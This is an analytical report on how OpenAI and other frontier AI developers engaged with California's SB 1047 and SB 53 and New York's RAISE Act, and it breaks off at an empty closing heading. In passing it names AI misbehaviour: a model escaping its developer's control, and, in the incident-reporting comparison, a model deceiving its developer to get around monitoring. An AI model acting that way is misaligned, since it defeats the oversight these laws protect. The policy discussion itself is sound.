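# Frontier AI companies' positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

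## The three bills and the ways a company can take a side

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California and New York debated three bills on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. All three arose from concern that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in September 2024. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. Congress had passed no such law, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the two states as setting de facto safety rules for frontier AI companies nationwide.

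The companies with a direct interest were those that build AI models at scale: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; Microsoft; Amazon; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Working out what each of them wanted takes some care, because companies address legislatures in several ways and headlines have room for little more than "supports" or "opposes".

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

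In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. SB 53 defines the term more precisely, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, so the threshold measures the total computation used in training, not the speed of the machines. Under the New York law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer also counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

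SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill's main duties apply to large frontier developers.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions. The committee also named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models, but it used the term in its everyday sense and did not check any of them against the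 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the same 10^26 threshold appears in a Utah bill that failed in 2026 and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, such as expert-level help with a pathogen, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against those thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing the model or using it heavily in-house. SB 53 also requires the plan to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), the handling of incidents, and the use of outside evaluators. This kind of plan is called a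 "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047, a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53, and a Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover deepfakes, bias or job losses.

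Several developers had safety frameworks before any state required one. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other companies already did, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. Anthropic was arguing for the bill and had a reason to make compliance look easy. But a year earlier, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had made a similar point about SB 1047, observing that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The word "claim" leaves open whether they did, since a company can publish a plan and not follow it. While the plan is voluntary, nobody can fine the company for that.

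SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework and comply with it, and failure to comply can bring a civil penalty. The developer still chooses what goes into the framework. It must explain how it sets thresholds, but the state does not tell it where to set them, so a company with a modest framework can fully comply.

### What each bill required, and what became of it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. It covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, along with some large modifications of those models. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety framework, protections against theft and misuse, and the ability to fully shut down the model. The bill would also have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed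 an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the June 2024 text defined mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Legislators amended the bill over the summer but kept the cost threshold, the shutdown requirement, the bar on release and the audits. Newsom vetoed it in a letter that O’Melveny’s *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) dates to 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

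SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of that veto. Newsom commissioned a group of academic and policy experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was rebuilding SB 53 around their recommendations. The law mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments narrowed the bill further, and the final version did not require third-party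 audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required a safety framework, safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues' *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments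 adopted SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that large frontier developers must register with the state by then.

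New York's governor signed the RAISE Act and the legislature then rewrote it, following a state custom called a chapter amendment. The governor names the changes she wants, signs the bill as passed, and relies on legislative leaders to pass a separate bill making the changes. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no formal rule obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, though no legislature has yet failed to. Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven. For the RAISE Act, she began with a draft that copied SB 53 almost word for word, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes, and legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in. "The RAISE Act" can therefore refer to two quite different texts, so a company that criticized it in June 2025 and praised it in 2026 may not have changed its mind.

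### The forms a position takes

A company's position on a bill is not legally binding, so the company can send a letter of support and then a letter of opposition days later. The ways of taking a position differ in how closely they tie the company to a specific bill text, and in how visible or damaging a reversal would be.

A registered letter ties it most closely. The company writes to the legislature about a numbered bill and states its position under one of a few conventional labels:

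- *Support*: the company wants the bill to pass as it stands.
- *Support if amended*: the company does not support the present text, but will if legislators make the changes it lists.
- *Oppose unless amended*: the company opposes the present text, and will stop if legislators make the changes it lists.
- *Oppose*: the company is against the bill.

Two companies could request identical changes to a bill, one under "support if amended" and the other under "oppose unless amended". If legislators refuse, the first company does not support the bill, and the second openly opposes it.

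Committee staff collect these positions and print them in the analysis that accompanies a bill. The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among others, as opposed. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet under "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter, those three groups thanked Wiener for recent improvements and asked for more, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Of the seven companies named above, only Anthropic is listed, in support. Staff cautioned in the analysis that Wiener's latest amendments had gone into print only the week before, and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. A listed position may therefore refer to an earlier version of the bill.

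Most of the names on the industry side of that list are trade associations, whose letters are harder to attribute to any one company. An association can oppose a bill that one of its members likes, and a member that dislikes the bill can let the association argue against it without going on record itself. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence of what a company wanted. Evidence that the company helped shape the letter or repeated its arguments elsewhere would be much stronger.

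A company can also write to a governor or legislator about AI policy without naming a bill. Such a letter may be detailed and may well influence the outcome. But it doesn't declare support or opposition, or propose line-by-line amendments, so the company can later say accurately that it took no position on the bill.

Statements to the press are even less precise, because a spokesperson gives a reporter a sentence or two and the reporter chooses the verb that describes the company's position. A formal document sometimes underlies the story, so it is worth looking for one.

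A company risks little by welcoming a law after the governor has signed it, since praise can no longer affect whether the bill passes. In July 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote approvingly for OpenAI about the California and New York laws, and a later Illinois one, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. This is reasonable evidence of OpenAI's view at the time, but poor evidence of what it wanted while the bills were open to change. On the day Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, however, the legislature had yet to pass the amendments that would align it with California's law. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step" that day, when praise could still help hold legislators to the deal.

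The last way a company can take a side is by spending money. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Companies and their executives can give to one that backs or attacks the legislators behind a bill. Donors cannot take back money already spent, so a donation is a more serious commitment than any letter. It is also harder to interpret, because a super PAC's advertisements need not mention AI and a donor may care about several issues at once. Lobbying is a separate activity, in which a company pays people to persuade officials already in office. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office claimed that the RAISE Act had passed despite millions in lobbying by large technology firms.

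### One company, two letters

OpenAI explicitly opposed SB 1047, whereas saying that it opposed SB 53 requires interpretation. ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024) and PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* both reported the company's opposition to SB 1047. The reports were based on a formal letter dated 21 August 2024, which OpenAI shared with PYMNTS. The letter was addressed to the bill's author, gave the bill's number and ended its subject line with the word "OPPOSE" (OpenAI, 2024).

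For SB 53, the nearest equivalent is a letter sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, about a month after Wiener overhauled the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked on OpenAI's behalf that California treat certain federal and European commitments as compliance with its own rules. He did not mention any bill or declare opposition to one. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds argued that the proposal directly targeted the core of pending legislation such as SB 53. The letter's date and subject make that interpretation plausible but do not prove it.

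The documents indicate that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright, but that in August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, it asked Governor Newsom for a different approach to state rules without declaring itself for or against the bill. OpenAI's later practice suggests that this was not simply a more general style it uses with governors than with legislators. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom about a bill on chatbots and children, cited the bill by number and ended the subject line with "SUPPORT".

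## OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its case for federal rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter of 21 August 2024 opposing SB 1047 and sent a copy to Newsom. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely, but argued that regulation should come from the federal government. Most of the letter is about which level of government should act, with very little about what developers should have to do.

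Legislators were still amending the bill when OpenAI wrote its letter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 August, before the letter, and 22 August, after it. McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* describes the concessions they had already made to the industry. They had dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and given its duties to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. They had also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, and removed the requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. OpenAI therefore opposed a milder bill than the one Wiener had introduced in February.

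### National security and scarce experts

Kwon first argued that the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are national security matters, best managed by federal bodies with the right expertise. He named the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies. He also named the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute within it. SB 1047 would instead have given enforcement to California's attorney general and created a state Board of Frontier Models, and Kwon objected to both.

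This argument covers only part of the bill. In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers had passed by 29 August, "critical harm" included harm from weapons, but also large-scale harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Those crimes were the ones in California's own Penal Code, and it's hard to see why a state should leave them to the National Security Council. It's less clear whether a state should handle cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the definition also covered.

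SB 1047's final text also gave federal experts a good deal of influence. It required state guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and it required developers to consider that guidance. Developers' safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract or where federal law preempted the bill. But consistency with federal guidance was only a minimum, so California could still have asked for more than federal agencies did.

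Kwon also argued that few experts understand these risks, and that if states competed with the federal government for them, every agency would end up with less expertise. How serious this would have been depends on how many experts California needed. The board would have had nine members, including one specialist each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Government Operations Agency would have needed staff to write regulations. Developers rather than the state would have hired the outside auditors, but probably from the same small pool of experts.

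Kwon's concern about the shortage is plausible, but he put no figures on it, and nobody else seems to have measured it. Almost two years later, a House committee was considering a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute's successor in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte said it was not yet possible to know how much money the center needed. He proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, then withdrew the proposal because the right number was unclear.

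### The patchwork and the threat of an exodus

Kwon also argued that a single set of federal policies, unlike a "patchwork of state laws," would encourage innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. He linked this argument to competition with China. He added that questions such as how open AI models should be overlap with export controls and investment rules, which are federal responsibilities. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government primarily regulates.

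In August 2024 the predicted patchwork of state laws did not yet exist, at least for catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The prediction was still reasonable, since New York legislators passed a bill with its own deadlines and fines less than a year later. They afterwards moved that bill much closer to California's law.

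Several conflicting laws would cost more to follow than one. But Kwon also claimed that SB 1047 by itself would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He didn't say which of its requirements would do this, or why the same requirements would do less damage if Congress imposed them, so it is difficult to tell whether he was objecting to state regulation or to the burden of regulation in general.

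He based the claim that companies would leave on a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She had told Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, even if its headquarters were elsewhere. The final text fits Wiener's account. It defined a developer by the training of a model and did not mention where the company was based, so moving headquarters to another state would not have exempted a company.

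Wiener's answer doesn't address the other half of Lofgren's warning, because a company could still have kept its best model out of California, though it would have lost a very large market. Wiener pointed out that technology companies had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law and that no exodus had followed. That is decent evidence about relocation, but weaker evidence about whether a developer would withhold a particular model. Kwon named no company that planned to relocate or withhold a model.

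Kwon also cited Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Mission Local reported that eight of the delegation's members had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Kwon never called the risks hypothetical, and doing so would have weakened his argument that they called for the involvement of the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies.

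### What Kwon left to the states, and the case at its best

Kwon suggested that states could still write targeted rules on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centers and power plants. This division would let states address many everyday harms from AI but leave the whole subject of SB 1047 to the federal government.

As evidence that the federal government was already handling that subject, he listed President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies, including OpenAI. He mentioned three international agreements as well: the Bletchley Declaration, the G7 Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration. Finally, he named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed:

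- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law;
- the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data;
- the NSF AI Education Act, which would fund AI training and education through the National Science Foundation.

Kwon introduced these as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but none of them would have done so. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* came closest, but its first title was headed "Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Standards". The other two were about research and education. OpenAI could support all three without accepting any new legal duty to test a model or delay a release.

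The case for federal rules is better than this list suggests. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Federal agencies have people cleared to see it, but a state board mostly would not, so it might set its thresholds in the wrong place or approve audits that miss the main danger. Developers train one model and sell it everywhere, so a mistake by a California board could affect users across the country. Kwon didn't mention security clearances, but Representative Josh Gottheimer did in November 2026, when he argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

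Gottheimer concluded that the government should conduct mandatory reviews of powerful models before release. The case for federal rules is most convincing on this point, though the 2024 letter is weakest there. Federal expertise is a good reason to prefer federal regulation if the federal government is going to regulate, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from regulating when the federal alternative is mainly voluntary standards.

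### Wiener's reply

Wiener said in a press release the same day that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and argues only that the matter belongs to Congress. PYMNTS quoted him agreeing that "ideally Congress would handle this", but he doubted that it would. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) includes his further argument that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law and its residents would have had no such protection. The example also counts against Kwon's comparison with the internet, because it shows a state regulating internet companies after Congress had failed to.

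Wiener argued that thorough testing would strengthen national security, and he cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general. Wiener summarized the bill as asking large AI companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk.

Taken literally, his claim about the provisions is wrong. Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and to the Board of Frontier Models, and the bill had significant provisions for both. The board had to approve the state's regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work, though it couldn't license or block individual models. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Since the bill mainly covered models that cost more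 than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would usually have been above $10 million.

The attorney general also kept some power to act against a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. The bill that the California Legislature passed allowed penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Silicon Republic reported that the August amendments had ended the state's ability to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but this overstated the change.

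Wiener was right that Kwon hadn't objected to the safety duties themselves, which included testing, cybersecurity protections, a shutdown requirement, annual audits and a bar on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Kwon mentioned the bill's safety frameworks only to argue that a state shouldn't oversee them. Silicon Republic reported that Wiener took this as an admission that the core of the bill was "reasonable and implementable", but that goes too far. Kwon had said he was outlining only "some of our key concerns", so OpenAI may well have had objections to the duties that it chose not to raise in public.

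Wiener also replied that the bill only asked companies to keep their promises, which was true of testing but not of much else. OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on safety and evaluations. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit, a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident, and an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. OpenAI would also have faced legal consequences for abandoning its commitments. This was the main change the bill would have made, though Wiener made it sound like a small addition, and Kwon's two objections were to exactly the parts that would have made the duties enforceable. Former OpenAI employees soon criticized the company's stance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself asked Congress in 2023 to regulate AI.

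### What became of the federal measures

The executive order lasted another five months. It was the most demanding item on Kwon's list because it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump reported in *House Document 119-28* that a new order had revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Kwon could not have known the result of the 2024 election, but he was writing less than three months before it, and a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, which he cannot do to a state law.

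The Future of AI Innovation Act had bipartisan support, and more than 45 organizations had urged its passage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate in December 2024, but it expired with that Congress. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 to authorize the renamed center. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) says the new version was reworked to reflect President Trump's priorities, and its standards were still voluntary.

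The CREATE AI Act came closer to passing. Axios (2024) reported that it was ready for a floor vote in both chambers by September 2024, but Congress didn't pass it. Members reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists a 29–0 committee vote on 25 June 2026 as the latest action. The pilot program that the bill would make permanent survived the end of Biden's order, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek bigger NSF role in AI education* notes that the NSF AI Education Act also stalled in 2024. Sponsors in both chambers have since reintroduced it.

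The House Science Committee approved the research and education bills in June 2026, along with a separate bill to give the federal AI center a basis in law. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* listed, among that bill's highlights, a ban on the center regulating, making rules or enforcing them. So even if Congress had passed everything OpenAI endorsed in 2024, no federal body would have gained the powers Kwon didn't want California to have.

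*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, December 2026) reported that advocates and some industry leaders were still urging Congress to act. Altman and other chief executives had signed an accord with Trump that September, but it was voluntary. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, California Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it, and Khanna still thought federal regulation was better. He was calling for an AI Safety Institute with the power to regulate how companies train their models. None of the three bills in Kwon's letter would have created such an institute.

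## OpenAI's request that California accept federal and EU commitments as compliance

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was moving through the California legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. He accepted that the state might have its own rules, but asked it to treat commitments that developers had already made elsewhere as compliance with them. Kwon had earlier wanted California to leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, but Congress had still passed none of the federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed in its letter against SB 1047.

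### What Lehane proposed

Lehane asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements when it signs "a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU Code of Practice or makes a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He gave the example of CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

OpenAI already met the federal condition and was about to meet the European one. Lehane wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code. The day after Lehane wrote, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the request that described the Code as one "which we also signed".

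Both conditions concern only whether a developer has made a commitment. Lehane did not discuss what should happen if a developer signed the Code and then broke it, or withdrew from its federal agreement. He also did not limit the request to particular state duties, so read literally, it would have covered publication, incident reports and whistleblower protections. However, he offered no statutory language and may not have meant to go that far.

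Nearly every large American developer could have used this route. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but could still have qualified through a federal agreement. If Newsom had accepted the proposal as written, SB 53 might not have regulated any large American developer.

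### What a company signs, and what it then owes

The EU's AI Act binds developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not they sign the Code, which is a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company signs by emailing a completed form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission says that companies that show compliance by adhering to the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other means.

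The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out substantial duties for the most advanced models. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies and analyzes the serious risks and decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it must justify. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain why the Code allowed that. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

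In some respects this is stricter than SB 53, under which a developer must explain how it handles risk and then do what it said. But the European duties were not yet enforceable when Lehane wrote. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. California would therefore have relied on a regulator that could not yet use these powers for SB 53's first seven months.

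California could also have checked little beyond whether a developer's name was on the Commission's public list. It would have had no right of its own to see the framework or the model reports, and EU confidentiality rules cover what signatories send to the AI Office. The model reports fall due when a developer puts a model on the European market, so the AI Office might receive no report on a model that a company released in California but held back from Europe.

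The federal route required less of developers. Lehane described OpenAI's arrangement as a commitment to work with CAISI on evaluating its models' "national security-related capabilities". He mentioned no duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents or protect employees. As nomadsvagabonds pointed out, such agreements are voluntary and individually negotiated, the tests may involve classified information, and California cannot enforce them. CAISI could tell a developer that a model was dangerous, but it had no regulatory power to stop the release. California could perhaps have confirmed little more than the existence of an agreement.

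### How the commitments compare with SB 53

Legislators narrowed SB 53 after Lehane's letter, so the bill pending on 11 August was tougher than the one Newsom signed. The maximum penalty had been $10 million and the audits would have begun in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. The table uses the final law, so it understates what California would have given up under the August bill.

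| | SB 53 as signed | Safety chapter of the EU Code | CAISI agreement, as Lehane described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Large developers publish their safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model; they may redact sensitive details | Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk; the AI Office gets the full documents | No duty mentioned |
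| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty mentioned |
| Whistleblowers | A legal ban on retaliation; large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel | Non-retaliation is one example of a "healthy risk culture" | No duty mentioned |
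| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, in a suit by the attorney general | None in the chapter itself; the Commission enforces the AI Act | None mentioned |

The most important difference between the EU and California rules is what developers must publish. European officials see more of a developer's safety work than California's do, but the public may see less of it. Publication matters because SB 53 did not create a specialist regulator to review each framework, and relies heavily on researchers, journalists and employees to compare what a company published with what it did. If California had accepted EU commitments as compliance, the documents could have stayed with EU officials, and nobody in California could have made that comparison.

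Neither the Code nor SB 53 is consistently stricter about reporting incidents. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code requires the developer to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. SB 53 requires no incident report in that case, because it counts theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. But if a model deceives its developer during ordinary work to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires a report within 15 days even if no harm follows. The Code might not set a deadline for the same event, because its deadlines depend on specific harms and breaches. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that California's threshold for reporting is much higher than in earlier drafts of the bill.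 The higher threshold reduces the burden on companies, but governments may learn less from near misses.

The whistleblower rules in California and the EU differ more. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue over retaliation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Code leaves most of this to other European law. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code wrote that legal protections were limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Neither European law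 nor such a channel would be likely to help a researcher in San Francisco.

California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and industry groups argued that this was enough. But the experts Newsom commissioned observed that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closes part of that gap by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that had signed the Code could have ignored its framework without violating SB 53, so an employee who reported this would have had a weaker claim to protection.

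### Duplication, expertise and competition

Lehane's first argument was that complying with both EU and California rules duplicates work. A developer that sells in both places has to maintain a safety framework, assess models before release and report incidents under both sets of rules. Because the definitions and deadlines differ, its lawyers have to examine the same event twice. That effort could go into safety work instead, and a second report adds little if both regulators need the same facts.

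Complying with SB 53 on top of federal and EU commitments probably adds a modest amount of work. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses international standards in its framework, so a company could write one framework to cover both and publish a redacted version in California. It can also put the required release information in a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model. Incident reporting is harder to combine because different events trigger a report.

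Like Kwon a year earlier, Lehane appealed to national security expertise, arguing that national bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do". nomadsvagabonds agreed that California should not run tests involving classified biological threats. But SB 53 required developers to disclose their own assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part; it did not require the state to test models. California could have required this disclosure while encouraging testing by CAISI.

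Lehane's confidence in the European side was premature as well. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They praised the office's staff but warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for the office.

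In the rest of the letter, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules held back their American rivals. The first claim has some support, since Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Lehane's proposal would not have changed that, because it would have relieved American developers of state duties without placing any on Chinese ones.

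He also asked California to exempt startups and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which many people blame for making housing slow and expensive to build. The comparison is poor, because CEQA requires environmental review before public agencies approve a project, and opponents can sue to block it. SB 53 requires no approval for models, and only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. The concern about startups was more reasonable, and legislators later raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Developers below that line still have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each frontier model.

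### Harmonization or substitution

OpenAI called its proposal harmonization, but a nomadsvagabonds post argued that it was really substitution. In the post's account, harmonization means aligning definitions and cutting repeated paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, following one government's rules counts as complying with the other's, so the second government loses its independent authority. The post puts sentences in quotation marks that do not appear in Lehane's letter, so it is an unreliable guide to his wording, but it describes the central request fairly.

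The same critic undersold the Code by describing it as voluntary and largely about giving information to regulators and customers on request. The AI Act behind the Code is compulsory, and signatories to the safety chapter must send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without waiting for a request. A company that signs and follows the Code does a good deal of safety work.

The weakness in OpenAI's proposal was that it would have given a signature on the Code more legal weight in California than it has in the EU. Lehane asked California to treat signing as enough. The Code's opening objectives state that even adhering to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, and the Commission can still examine what a signatory has done.

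A narrower request would have been easier to defend. OpenAI could have asked California to accept a European incident report in place of a state one if the developer sent the state a copy, or to accept a framework written for the AI Office if the developer also published it. Either would have reduced duplication and left the attorney general able to act. Lehane proposed neither, though he wrote that OpenAI would consider being the first company to sign a "California Approach" reinforcing the federal and European standards.

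### What California adopted

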